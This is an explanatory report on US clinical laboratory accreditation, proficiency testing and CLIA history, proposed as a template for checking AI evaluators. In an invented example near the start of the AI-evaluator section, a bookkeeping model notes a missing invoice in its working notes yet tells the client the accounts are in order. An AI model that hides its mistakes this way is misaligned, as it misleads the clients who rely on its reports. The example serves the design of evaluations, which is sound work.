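# Clinical laboratory accreditation and proficiency testing as a template for AI evaluators

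## How are clinical laboratories checked, and why compare AI evaluators with them?

A clinical laboratory examines blood, urine, tissue and other material from the human body to help doctors diagnose, prevent or treat disease. In the United States, these laboratories must follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which Congress passed after scandals over unreliable results. CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments*, an overview from the federal public health agency, describes standards for every US site that tests human specimens for health purposes, with exceptions such as forensic work and certain workplace drug tests. Each site needs a federal certificate. Sites that run more than the simplest tests are also inspected regularly, and for many substances they must analyse samples from an outside body, which grades their results.

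AI policy researchers have recently proposed similar checks for the organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Whether such checks would suit AI evaluators depends on details of laboratory work that few outsiders see. Most of these details come up when a laboratory handles an ordinary tube of blood.

### From the arm to the report

Suppose a doctor suspects diabetes and orders a fasting glucose test. Glucose is the *analyte*, the substance the test measures. *Guidelines and Recommendations for Laboratory Analysis* (Sacks, Arnold and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold for diabetes at 126 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in plasma, the liquid part of the blood, after at least eight hours without food. In most cases, it recommends a second abnormal result before diagnosis.

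The rules for clinical laboratories start before any blood is tested. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Test request* (2023) requires the laboratory to have a request from an authorised person. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specimen submission, handling, and referral* also requires written procedures for preparing the patient, for collecting, labelling, storing and transporting the specimen, and for deciding when to reject one.

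How a blood sample is handled before testing affects the result, because the cells in the tube are still alive and go on consuming glucose. Gupta, Yasmin and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Dependent Analysis of Blood Glucose Stability*, measured the effect in 172 paired samples at a medical college in India. In serum (the liquid that remains after blood clots) left in its original tube at room temperature, mean glucose fell from 148 mg/dL to 136 after four to six hours, to 78 after twelve to fourteen, and to 38 after about a day. When staff had moved the serum to a fresh tube, the mean after 24 hours was 149. With the average losses in the original tube, a patient whose true fasting value was 148, well into the diabetic range, would look healthy by the next morning even if the instrument were flawless.

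The laboratory then analyses the sample using a *method*, the procedure that turns the analyte into a signal that an instrument can read. *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* describes a common method for glucose, the hexokinase method. The enzyme hexokinase converts the glucose into a second compound. Another enzyme oxidises that compound, producing NADH, which absorbs ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 340 nanometres. More glucose produces more NADH, which absorbs more light. Gupta and colleagues used different enzymes, so two laboratories can measure the same analyte by different chemistry. An impurity that interferes with one method may not affect the other.

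*Calibration* links an absorption reading to a glucose concentration. The laboratory runs materials of known concentration and adjusts the instrument until its response matches them. *Analytic Systems*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), calls for calibration materials that trace back to a reference method or a reference material of known value, if possible. Laboratories must also verify the calibration at least every six months, with a low, a middle and a high value.

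Instruments drift between calibrations, and reagents age. *Daily quality control* is there to catch this. On each day that it tests patients, a laboratory measuring a quantity such as glucose must by default also run two control materials of different concentrations. If the controls come out wrong, it may not report the patients' results. Gupta and colleagues published their own control figures, which show how good a working laboratory's measurements are:

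| Control material | Supplier's target (mg/dL) | Laboratory's mean over 50 runs | Laboratory's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 115 | 115.09 | 4.84 |
| Abnormal | 275 | 267.08 | 12.64 |

On average, the laboratory's readings matched the normal target almost exactly and were about 3% below the abnormal one. Single readings varied more, and from that variation Gupta and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of one measurement near the normal level at about ±8.4%. For a reading of 126, that gives a range of roughly 115 to 137, which is one good reason to repeat the test before diagnosing diabetes.

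After the analysis, the laboratory reports the result, and a clinician has to read it, interpret it and tell the patient. If the laboratory finds that it reported a wrong result, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires it to promptly notify whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep copies of both reports.

Van Moll, Egberts and colleagues (2023), in *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors*, divided the testing process into 36 steps, with 25 before the analysis, three during it and eight after it. They then sorted 327 incident reports from a Dutch teaching hospital. Errors before the analysis made up 77.1%, errors during it 13.5%, and errors after it 8.0%. Analytical errors were more likely to cause serious harm, with eight of the 44 having major or disastrous consequences for the patient, compared with ten of the 252 earlier errors. Staff filed these reports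 voluntarily, so the shares cover only errors that somebody noticed and reported, and a lost tube is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. Even so, the review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* also puts most errors before the analysis, at 62% to 68%.

### Three outside checks

Laboratories do their own calibration and run their own daily controls. They can carelessly skip this work, or do it carefully and still get consistently wrong results because their calibration material is inaccurate. CLIA therefore adds three external checks, which people often confuse with one another.

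*Certification* is the federal government's permission to test patient samples. The statute, in the copy that Counsel Stack hosts, bars anyone from soliciting or accepting human material for laboratory examination without a certificate that covers that category of test. A certificate lasts at most two years. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), formerly the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), issues the certificates. CMS also runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. According to *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA)*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), CMS certifies laboratories, inspects them and enforces the rules, the FDA sorts tests by complexity, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supplies research and technical standards.

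*Accreditation* is a recognised private body's finding, after an inspection, that a laboratory meets that body's standards. It is voluntary and is one route to certification. CMS deems an accredited laboratory to meet the federal requirements, an arrangement usually called deemed status, so the laboratory can receive a "certificate of accreditation". The government or its agent inspects laboratories that do not seek accreditation, and eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* provides for a "certificate of compliance" for those that pass.

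CMS approves an accreditor only if its requirements are at least as strict as the federal ones, a condition that CMS (2026) restated in June when it widened one accreditor's remit. CMS's *List of Approved Accreditation Organizations Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA)* (2025) names seven. Two of them accredited most of the laboratories in the May 2023 count, CMS's *Number of CLIA Certificate of Accreditation Laboratories by Accreditation Organization* (2023). The College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional body of physicians who specialise in laboratory diagnosis, had 6,427 laboratories, and COLA had 6,144. The other five had about 2,300 between them, most of which were accredited by the Joint Commission, which is better known for accrediting hospitals.

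*Proficiency testing* checks the accuracy of a laboratory's results. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, defines it as the testing of unknown samples that a CMS-approved provider sends to a laboratory. *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, a 2013 guide by CDC scientists in the trade magazine MLO, describes the process. About three times a year, the provider sends samples for each analyte, usually five. The laboratory reports its results, and the provider checks whether each one falls within a fixed margin of a target value. For most analytes, a laboratory needs four correct results out of five to pass. It is not sanctioned for an isolated failure, but it receives a formal citation if it fails two out of three consecutive rounds. Both accredited and government-inspected laboratories must take part.

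CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* also requires laboratories to treat these samples as they treat patients' specimens, with the same instrument or method and the same number of repeats, and forbids sending them to another laboratory. CMS overstates what proficiency testing covers when it describes it there as a way to validate "the entire testing process". The samples arrive by courier, so they can't reveal earlier errors, such as a doctor ordering the wrong test, a nurse putting the wrong name on a specimen, or blood being left on its cells overnight in a collection centre. Proficiency testing therefore misses most of the errors in the Dutch reports. It does check whether the laboratory's measurements are accurate, and the CDC scientists point out that it is the only external measure of performance that CLIA requires. Inspections can miss inaccurate measurements, because a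 laboratory with good records and well-trained staff can still report glucose results that are 15% too low.

The bodies' roles overlap. CAP accredits laboratories and is also one of the two providers that CMS approves for proficiency testing in gynaecological cytology, the reading of Pap smears.

### The evaluator in the laboratory's place

In this report, an *AI evaluator* is an organisation or person that tests an AI model and reports on its abilities or behaviour. Some evaluators test for abilities, such as breaking into a computer network. Others test for a *disposition*, which is how a model tends to behave across situations, such as whether it deceives its users.

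Here is an invented example of the second kind. A company plans to sell a model as a bookkeeping assistant, and an evaluator wants to know whether the model hides its own mistakes. The evaluator writes 200 bookkeeping tasks, each with an invoice missing, so the totals cannot be right. After the model does the work, the evaluator poses as the client and asks whether the accounts are in order. Two graders read every reply next to the model's working notes and count the cases in which the model mentions the gap in its notes but tells the client that the accounts are in order. They find 14, and the evaluator reports a rate of 7%.

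That figure resembles a glucose result in that the people who rely on it cannot check it themselves. A patient cannot feel the difference between 120 and 130 mg/dL, and a member of the public cannot tell a model that deceives its clients 7% of the time from one that does so 2% of the time. The parts correspond as follows.

| Laboratory medicine | AI evaluation | In the two examples |
|---|---|---|
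| Laboratory | AI evaluator | Hospital laboratory; the author of the 200 tasks |
| Specimen | Model, in one particular version | Tube of blood; the bookkeeping assistant |
| Analyte | Disposition | Glucose; the tendency to hide mistakes |
| Method | Test scenarios and scoring rules | Hexokinase reaction; the tasks and the graders' count |
| Patient | The public | Person with suspected diabetes; the firm's clients |

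The first row matters most because it is easy to confuse checking an evaluator with checking the models it tests. Certification, accreditation and proficiency testing are checks on the laboratory. A laboratory that correctly reports a dangerously high glucose value has done its job well, and so would an evaluator that correctly reports a deceptive model. In this comparison the evaluator is being checked, so its accreditation would be no evidence that the models it tests are safe.

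AI evaluators currently have no equivalent of the laboratory's three checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems, and warns that inconsistent methods may give unreliable results. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues state in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist, although some US states have begun to legislate. They want evaluators to take proficiency tests like those of forensic laboratories, with some tests hidden in routine work where feasible, so that evaluators do not know which cases are real. They do not say what such a test would contain.

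The difficulty starts with that omission. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors must be free to define their own metrics and decide how to elicit the property they are looking for. Federal rules give laboratories a similar freedom by letting them develop methods in-house, but a laboratory that does so must establish the method's accuracy, precision, and vulnerability to interfering substances before it reports any patient's result. An evaluator could check precision by running the 200 tasks again and seeing whether the result is still 7%. Accuracy is harder to establish because it means closeness to the true value, and it is not obvious who knows the true rate at which the bookkeeping assistant hides its mistakes.

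Laboratory oversight can mostly rely on two assumptions, that somebody knows the right answer and that the measured property stays the same between measurements. Both appear in the federal rule for proficiency-testing programmes, which FindLaw reproduces. A programme must have a "scientifically defensible process" for determining the correct result of each sample, and its samples must, with a few exceptions such as cytology, be uniform and remain stable for as long as participants need to analyse them. Without a known answer, a grader has nothing to grade against, and if the property changes between measurements, two laboratories can disagree and both be right.

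People have to work to make either assumption true for glucose. A supplier has to work out what its control material contains, and the serum in the Indian study held its value for a day only because someone had spun the tube and drawn the liquid off the cells. The closest equivalent for a model is to fix one version and one set-up and test only that. Kalkar and colleagues recommend something similar. They say a finding should cover a specific version under stated conditions, be reviewed when the developer ships an update, and not carry over automatically to another setting, because a system's performance can change with its configuration and use. Even within those limits, it is harder to establish that a disposition stays the same than that the model's files do.

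## Which failures produced the US laboratory rules?

Laboratory directors found the problem before any regulator did. According to the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene's *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing*, in 1945 the Philadelphia physician F. William Sunderman and colleagues from around Pennsylvania sent serum samples to one another's laboratories and compared the results. The results were poor enough that a committee of the state medical society asked for a wider check on the chemical measurements hospitals made most often.

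Sunderman and W. P. Belk published the wider survey in 1947. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) reports that volunteer laboratories in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware tested 12 samples. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* adds that about 60 laboratories received solutions of nine substances in water. On average, only 35% of the results were satisfactory, while about half were unsatisfactory and 15% were gross errors. Such samples are easy to grade because whoever prepares them can calculate the right answer from the weight of the chemical and the volume of water.

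Belk and Sunderman meant the exercise to teach. They believed that a competent director who learned of an error would fix it (Ehrmeyer and Laessig, *Proficiency Testing 1995-2000*, 1995). Professional bodies took up the idea. In 1949 the College of American Pathologists (CAP) sent samples to 650 laboratories and heard back from about 500, according to its own history page, *First CAP Chemistry Survey*. The results varied so much that the board delayed publishing them, partly for fear that they would be used against pathologists. Sunderman started his own monthly testing service the same year (ADLM, *F. William Sunderman, MD*), and CAP opened its surveys to non-members in 1961 (*Seventy-five years of service*). Even so, only about 2,000 of perhaps 12,000 to 14,000 laboratories in the country subscribed to voluntary programmes before 1967.

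AI evaluators could copy part of this now. If sixty of them tested the same version of the bookkeeping assistant for hidden mistakes, the spread of their answers would show how far to trust a single evaluator's 7%, even if nobody knew the true rate. But they could not grade the answers as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, because they have no counterpart to Belk and Sunderman's solutions.

### Mail-order laboratories and the 1967 law

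Two events in the mid-1960s drew the federal government into regulating laboratories. In 1965 Walter Cronkite presented a CBS television programme on poor work by some mail-order laboratories, and in 1966 Medicare began paying for older people's tests. According to Brooke's *Quality Clinical Laboratory Services for the American People* (1970), only six states then required laboratories to have any kind of licence, while most states and cities licensed barber shops. Medicare set standards for independent laboratories, but the law barred the government from applying them to hospital laboratories, which probably did more than half of all testing.

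The most quoted figure in the debate came from David Sencer, director of the federal disease centre in Atlanta that later became CDC. Citing a set of proficiency-testing studies, he told a Senate subcommittee that laboratories had got wrong results in "more than 25 percent of all tests analyzed by these studies". Twenty-two pathologists submitted rebuttals, according to *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* (Mahkorn, 1995), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. When Sunderman challenged the figure, the only data Sencer gave to support it were Sunderman's own, which were by then 22 years old. Brooke, who worked at Sencer's centre, recalls that others thought 25% was too low.

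Neither side had the data to settle the dispute. In 1971 the government hired the National Bureau of Standards to run a national survey, and the bureau found that earlier studies differed so much in date, size and substances tested that nobody could validly combine them. Sencer's figure described the answers in one collection of studies, so it could not serve as an error rate for the country's patients, although people treated it as one.

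Congress passed CLIA 1967, which required a federal licence for laboratories that accepted specimens from other states. It exempted laboratories in states whose own rules were at least as strict. It also exempted small laboratories that one or two doctors ran for their own patients, because legislators considered that testing part of practising medicine. Doctors' offices did an estimated 300 million of the country's 1.3 billion tests a year.

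According to *Quality Laboratory Performance* (Laessig and Ehrmeyer, 1995), CLIA 1967 was based on the theory that laboratories would produce accurate results if they were required to do what good laboratories did, such as running controls and keeping a procedure manual. The law also required proficiency testing, but it was vague about what counted as passing and left that to the companies and societies that ran the tests. The National Bureau of Standards examined two years of results and found no meaningful change in the licensed laboratories' average accuracy.

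### Pap smears by the piece

The push for a stronger law came from newspapers. In February 1987 Walter Bogdanich of the *Wall Street Journal* published a long article on laboratory errors that opened with the cancer death of Janice Johnson, a 34-year-old mother of two. By Mahkorn's summary, it dealt mainly with Pap smears and cholesterol screening in shopping malls, and it attacked the lack of government regulation. The *Journal* also reported that year that Pap smears missed cancer or abnormal cells 20 to 40% of the time, which would make the test one of the least accurate in the laboratory. The figure appears in *Quality Assurance and Disciplinary Action for Independent Clinical Laboratories* (1989), a study by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services.

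For a Pap smear, a doctor or nurse takes cells from the cervix and puts them on a glass slide. A technician called a cytotechnologist stains the slide and searches it under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or may become so. Early cervical cancer usually has no symptoms, so a woman usually has no other warning if the technician misreads her slide.

The 20 to 40% is a false-negative rate, which is the share of people with the condition whom the test misses. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* gives the example of a laboratory that screens 1,000 slides, finds 20 abnormal ones and misses five. Its false-negative rate is five out of 25, or 20%, although it read 995 slides correctly. CDC put the lowest rate a laboratory could reach by eye at about 5%, and treated anything above 20% as a possible sign of trouble. Some misses occur because the doctor did not collect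 any abnormal cells, and the *Journal*'s range, as the Inspector General quotes it, does not separate these from laboratory errors.

CDC's example also helps explain how careless screening could go on for years, because a technician who called all 1,000 slides normal without looking would be right 97.5% of the time.

Many laboratories paid technicians by the slide. The professional bodies recommended 80 slides a day, but experts told the Inspector General of technicians who read 200 to 300, some by working a second shift elsewhere. An eight-hour day allows six minutes per slide at 80 slides and two minutes at 240. California already had a legal limit of 75. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, published in May 1988, the limit only stopped laboratories from asking for more, so technicians could still volunteer, and with starting salaries as low as $14,000 many did. The president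 of the state's association of cytotechnologists estimated that about 150 cytotechnologists in the Los Angeles area had two jobs and read 150 to 250 slides a day.

The same article reports that three laboratories told one patient, Loretta Embree, over four years that her smears were normal. A fourth laboratory then found abnormal cells, which a doctor had to destroy by freezing. A pathologist who reviewed her old slides said that laboratories had misdiagnosed at least four of them.

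### The Inspector General's study

Congress held hearings in the spring and summer of 1988 on Pap smears and on tests for cholesterol, drugs and HIV. Richard Kusserow, the Inspector General of HHS, testified and released a draft of his study. His staff had surveyed the agencies that inspected laboratories in all 50 states, interviewed about 50 experts and reviewed federal records on independent laboratories, of which there were about 4,500.

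From 1985 to 1987, HCFA, as CMS was then called, removed 78 laboratories from Medicare, less than 2% of the independent laboratories. It removed 53 completely and 25 for particular kinds of test, 22 of those for failing proficiency tests. The low number does not by itself show weak enforcement, because many laboratories dropped a test or improved when a state threatened them. But state inspectors also complained that HCFA did not act on their cases. "Many of our cases just die on the vine," one said. Of the 37 laboratories that HCFA removed in 1987, three went on receiving Medicare payments without interruption.

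Inspections had become rarer. To save money, HCFA required states to visit only 68% of laboratories each year, and it sent inspectors no more often to bad laboratories than to good ones. Idaho had one inspector for every six laboratories, while seven states had one for 60 or more. When an inspector did find a fault, the laboratory could clear its record by submitting an acceptable correction plan, and in some cases nobody checked for another year or two whether it had carried out the plan. The inspection form dated from a time when laboratories did most tests by hand.

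Proficiency testing also had no national passing scores. Some states required 70% and others 80% for the same kind of test, so one state might remove a laboratory that another would have kept. For HIV antibody tests, New York required a score of 100%, while Oregon accepted 75%.

Congress passed CLIA later in 1988, and several of its provisions line up with the study.

| What the Inspector General found | What CLIA did |
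|---|---|
| No national passing scores | Ordered uniform criteria and a grading system for proficiency testing |
| Special oversight of Pap smears in only about 10% of states | Ordered national standards, including a limit on slides per person per day and rules on rescreening |
| Removal from Medicare as the main penalty | Added lesser penalties, such as fines and compulsory plans of correction |
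| Too few inspections, aimed at no one in particular | Allowed inspections with or without notice, but left the targeting to HCFA |
| Payments to laboratories already removed | Nothing |

CLIA also wrote into law the rule that laboratories must treat proficiency-test samples like patients' specimens. Its biggest change, which the study had not examined, was to cover nearly every laboratory in the country, including those in doctors' offices.

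### Central Pathology

The case that best matched the newspaper stories became public after Congress had acted. Central Pathology Services, in Tarzana, California, read almost 700,000 Pap smears a year, more than half of Southern California's total. The Los Angeles Times' *Citing Public Safety, State Shuts Down Pap Test Lab* reported that its full-time technicians had to read 100 slides a day and earned an extra dollar for each additional slide.

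In January 1989 federal inspectors reread 1,258 randomly chosen smears from the laboratory. They put its error rate as high as 12%, said it had missed conditions ranging from herpes to cervical cancer, and found that it had issued results for blank slides. HHS stopped paying for its Pap smears. California then sent 20 inspectors, who found wrong diagnoses in 21% of 1,103 smears, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Offers to Pay for Reanalysis of Pap Smears*. In April the state ordered the laboratory to close immediately. The laboratory's lawyer insisted the true error rate was about 3%, and the company denied issuing results for blank slides.

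No judge or reference method could establish which of the three rates was right, but even the federal rate was more than double the 5% that the newspaper reported as typical. At the state's demand, an affiliated company offered to pay for other laboratories to reread five years of smears. The company wrote to nearly 15,000 doctors and let them decide whether to tell their patients.

HCFA and California did all this before CLIA's rules existed. HHS had proposed new regulations in 1988, but had based them on the older law and had to rewrite them. CLIA applied to about 160,000 laboratories, up from about 12,000 under the old rules. HHS published the final regulations in 1992, and enforcement began that September. Doctors' offices did not have to join proficiency testing until January 1994. The examination of individual Pap smear readers, which Congress had ordered because of the scandal that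 led to the law, took even longer.

### "Legislation by anecdote"

Pamela Nash of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry called CLIA "legislation by anecdote, not by overwhelming evidence", and Mahkorn quotes her with approval. One of the anecdotes looks weak. A senator called a woman with cervical cancer to testify, although an expert who had reviewed a malpractice suit over her case had found no laboratory error. Mahkorn also quotes the complaint that no federal witness admitted that the government already had authority over the "Pap mills" under CLIA 1967 and could have closed any of them at any time. Reason's *A Woman's Worry* reports that cytologists also objected that none of the laboratories to blame had accreditation from CAP or the American Society of Cytology. Both bodies opposed the law, and cytologists would have preferred a simple requirement that such laboratories get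 accredited.

The critics were largely right that officials had left existing powers unused. The best evidence comes from the Inspector General, who told HHS in 1981 that it had no effective way to remove bad laboratories and no national standard for proficiency testing, and who found much the same seven years later. The closure of Central Pathology shows that the old powers worked when officials used them.

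"At any time" overstates HCFA's power, because removing a laboratory meant a long exchange of citations and replies that, one state official said, "can go on for years". Removal was in practice the only federal penalty, so HCFA had no suitable penalty for a laboratory that was merely careless. A new law was not the only remedy. Congress had already told HCFA in 1987 to write rules for lesser penalties, and that December CDC had proposed a national pass mark of 80%. HHS had not finished either task when CLIA superseded them.

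The charge that CLIA rested on thin evidence also has some merit. The Inspector General counted inspections and penalties and collected officials' opinions, but he did not measure how often laboratories were wrong or how many patients were harmed. Of the state officials who responded to him, 80% thought that inspections identified the problem laboratories. He considered the public's worry about HIV tests exaggerated. Congress had ordered five studies of such questions, due by 1990, including one on how inaccurate results harm patients. When the final rules came out in 1992, HHS had not started any of the studies, and its officials said they had no money for them.

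The evidence was weakest for doctors' offices, where CLIA made the most difference. The scandals had come from large commercial laboratories, and a 1992 search of the medical literature found no data on whether errors in office tests had harmed patients. HCFA expected the rules to add between $1.2 billion and $2.1 billion a year to the cost of office testing, and conceded that it had no irrefutable proof of any benefit. Mahkorn, a doctor at an inner-city clinic, had stopped doing on-the-spot strep throat tests because of the expense, and describes a patient who went five days without treatment as a result.

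Once doctors' offices had to take part in proficiency testing, some evidence of their performance became available. Ehrmeyer and Laessig cite Californian figures in which 29% of the offices failed two out of three successive rounds for at least one analyte. An office that tests for many analytes has more chances to fail one, but the results don't support the idea that doctors' own laboratories had been fine all along.

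## What does US law require of a laboratory, and how does that rise with the difficulty of the test?

CLIA's requirements depend on which tests a laboratory runs, so doctors' offices like the Californian ones can avoid proficiency testing altogether by offering only the simplest tests. Federal rules sort tests into *waived*, *moderate complexity* and *high complexity*. Moderate complexity includes a subcategory called *provider-performed microscopy* (PPM), which covers a few microscope examinations that doctors do themselves.

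The category applies to a particular test system (the instrument, reagents and instructions together), so tests for the same analyte can fall into different categories. A dipstick that detects glucose in urine is waived, and so is a finger-prick glucose meter that the FDA has cleared for home use. The hexokinase method on a hospital analyser is normally of moderate complexity.

### What each category requires

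Under the rules in the eCFR, a test can be waived if the FDA has cleared it for home use, if it is so simple and accurate that the chance of a wrong result is negligible, or if doing it incorrectly poses no reasonable risk of harm to the patient. The original list includes urine pregnancy tests and tests for hidden blood in stool. A site that runs only waived tests needs a certificate and must follow the manufacturers' instructions. CDC's *Test Complexities* confirms that no other CLIA requirements apply. Inspectors do not visit these sites routinely, but they may come after a complaint or when they suspect a serious danger to health. They may also visit at random to check whether a site is running tests it isn't allowed to run, or collect information on whether a test should be waived.

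Provider-performed microscopy (PPM) covers examinations such as looking for pinworm or checking urine sediment for cells. A doctor, dentist or midlevel practitioner (such as a nurse practitioner) must do the examination personally during the patient's visit. The specimen must be perishable, or of a kind where delay could make the result less accurate. The staffing and quality control rules of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) apply, but inspectors do not routinely check compliance.

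Laboratories that run other moderate-complexity tests, or any high-complexity ones, must meet the full set of requirements, including an inspection every two years. A new laboratory can test patients under a temporary registration certificate until an inspector or accreditor has checked it, according to a CMS filing on OMB.report.

Proficiency testing is compulsory only for the analytes on a federal list. According to the State of Tennessee's *Proficiency Testing (PT)*, a laboratory must verify the accuracy of its other nonwaived tests twice a year. It can split a patient's specimen with another laboratory that offers the same test, or check some of its results with a different test. Splitting a specimen does not require anyone to know the true value, but if both laboratories make the same error, the comparison will not reveal it.

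CDC notes that the standards for moderate- and high-complexity testing differ only in their staff requirements. A person with a high-school diploma and documented training can run moderate-complexity tests, but high-complexity tests generally require at least an associate degree in a laboratory science or its equivalent. High-complexity laboratories also need a technical supervisor. ADLM (2026), a professional society for laboratory medicine, opposed CMS's proposal in October to stop requiring board certification of the doctoral scientists who direct high-complexity laboratories.

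| | Waived | PPM | Moderate complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | No federal qualifications | Doctor, dentist or midlevel practitioner | Qualified director; trained testing staff | Higher qualifications; technical supervisor |
| Quality control | As the manufacturer instructs | CLIA rules, where controls exist | CLIA rules | Same as moderate |
| Proficiency testing | None | Usually only the twice-yearly accuracy check | Compulsory for listed analytes | Same as moderate |
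| Routine inspection | None | None | Every two years | Every two years |
| Share of laboratories, May 2023 | 80% | 9% | 11%, together with high | See moderate |

The shares come from CMS's *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023), which leaves out laboratories that a state licenses under its own approved programme. The 11% consists of 6% with certificates of compliance and 5% with certificates of accreditation. CMS's *Compliance Laboratories by Certification Schedule (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023) counts 15,561 laboratories in the first group, which the government inspects. If those are 6% of the total, about 200,000 sites have waivers. More than a third of the 15,561 run 2,000 tests a year or fewer, and 188 run more than a million.

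### Scoring a test

The FDA scores a test on seven criteria to decide whether its complexity is moderate or high. According to the FDA's *CLIA Categorizations*, staff read the test's package insert and give it 1, 2 or 3 points on each criterion. Scores of 1 and 3 have written descriptions, and a 2 is for anything in between. A total of 12 or less means moderate complexity, and anything above 12 means high.

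The table applies the scorecard to two tests: a glucose test on an automated analyser, and a PCR test for the COVID virus in which a technician does much of the work by hand. PCR copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. The scores are illustrative and not the FDA's own.

| Criterion | 1 point | 3 points | Glucose | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Minimal; learnable on the job | Specialised | 1 | 3 |
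| Training and experience | Minimal training, limited experience | Specialised training or substantial experience | 2 | 3 |
| Preparing reagents | Stable, and prepackaged or premeasured | Perishable, or measured out by hand | 1 | 3 |
| Operating steps | Automatic or easy to control | Need close monitoring, exact timing or accurate pipetting | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration, control and proficiency-test materials | Stable, with calibration and control materials easy to get | Perishable, or no control materials | 1 | 2 |
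| Troubleshooting and maintenance | Automatic or clearly described | Need decisions or special skills | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretation and judgement | Minimal | Extensive | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7** | **21** | **9** | **19** |

The glucose analyser does its own pipetting and timing, its reagents come in sealed packs, and suppliers sell stable control serum. It gets 2 points each for training and maintenance because someone has to look after the machine and recognise when it is going wrong. In the PCR test, the technician extracts the genetic material and handles enzymes that spoil if they get warm. A trace of one sample in the next tube can produce a false positive, and finding the source takes experience. Control materials exist but need careful storage, so the test scores 2 on that criterion. Both totals are far enough from the cut-off that changing one disputed point would not change either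 test's category. LabCE's *Levels of Testing Complexity*, a training page, also gives PCR testing for COVID as its example of high complexity.

A test counts as high complexity without going through the scorecard if the FDA has not yet categorised it, or if a laboratory developed it or modified it from the approved instructions. The manufacturer of a moderate-complexity test can apply for a waiver. According to G2 Intelligence's *FDA updates 2008 guidance on categories of lab testing*, the device must be simple to use, and studies at the kinds of sites that will use it must show that it is accurate and carries an insignificant risk of wrong results.

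### When there is nothing to check the test against

Of the seven criteria, only the one on calibration, control and proficiency-test materials concerns whether a laboratory can check its results against something known. A test gets 3 points if these materials may be perishable, or if control materials do not exist. A test without calibration material cannot get 1 point, because the 1-point description requires that material to be readily available, but the text does not clearly give such a test 3 points. A test can still get 1 point if nobody makes proficiency-test samples for it, because the 1-point description requires those samples to be stable only "when available".

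Missing controls also have little effect on a test's category. They add at most two points, so a test that scores 1 on everything else reaches only 9 and stays in moderate complexity. They move a test into high complexity only if it would otherwise have scored 11 or 12. Even then, CLIA requires better-qualified staff but not more inspections or stricter quality control.

The lack of controls leads to lighter oversight for PPM, since one condition for the category is that no control materials exist to monitor the whole testing process. The practical reason is that live organisms in a fresh specimen can die on the way to a better-equipped laboratory, so a doctor who looks at once may well get a more accurate answer. But the main safeguard is then the doctor's skill, which inspectors do not routinely check.

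As of August 2026, the regulations still assign reviews of the scorecard's criteria to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee, which HHS dissolved in 2025, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's briefing *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026). In July 2026, CMS and CDC asked for public comment on modernising the rules, many of whose technical standards have changed little since 1992. Among other things, they asked what makes it hard for laboratories to set performance standards for tests that the FDA has not reviewed.

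### From a plan of correction to losing the certificate

Enforcement usually begins with a plan of correction. According to Tennessee's guide, when a state surveyor cites a laboratory for failing proficiency testing, the laboratory has ten days to send an acceptable plan, with proof that it has retrained staff or obtained technical help. If it fails three rounds in a row, or three out of five, the state sends the case to CMS, which can order the laboratory to stop testing for the analyte it failed.

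For more serious or persistent faults, CMS can impose alternative sanctions, principal sanctions or both. Alternative sanctions are the lesser penalties that CLIA introduced, while principal sanctions are suspending, limiting or revoking the laboratory's certificate and cancelling its Medicare payments. Sending proficiency-test samples to another laboratory carries separate penalties. If CMS revokes a certificate, the laboratory must stop all patient testing, whereas under the older system removal from Medicare stopped only the government's payments.

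Laboratories can appeal to an administrative law judge. A laboratory that requests a hearing on time generally keeps its certificate until the judge decides, unless conditions there pose an imminent and serious risk to health. Medicare payments stop on the date in CMS's notice, even if the appeal is pending. At least on paper, this rule addresses the Inspector General's complaint about payments to laboratories that HCFA had already removed. CMS's *Laboratory Performance* also describes a public registry, updated every year, that lists sanctioned laboratories and the reasons for the sanctions.

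Until recently, CMS could punish a waived laboratory only by suspending, limiting or revoking its certificate. A final rule in the Federal Register (2023) allowed it to impose the alternative sanctions on these laboratories too.

### The laboratories without routine inspection

Waived testing has grown sharply among doctors' offices, where the evidence for CLIA was weakest to begin with. By CMS's count, the number of office laboratories with waivers rose from 28,951 in 1995 to 75,964 in 2015, while the number with certificates of compliance fell from 25,286 to 11,721. Once accredited offices are included, the share subject to routine inspection fell from 41% to 14%. CMS attributes the shift partly to new technology and to how insurers pay for tests. Many offices may have bought easier tests, which would be a good outcome if those tests are as reliable in ordinary use as they were in the manufacturers'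 studies.

How often waived tests give patients wrong results is largely unknown. Waived laboratories do not take part in compulsory proficiency testing, so they have no failure rate to compare with the 29% from California. Federal surveyors who visited samples of waived sites in the early 2000s found many that lacked the manufacturer's current instructions or skipped the control checks in them. This is worrying because following the instructions is nearly all that CLIA requires of these sites. But it doesn't show how often their results were wrong, since a site can skip a control and still report the right answer.

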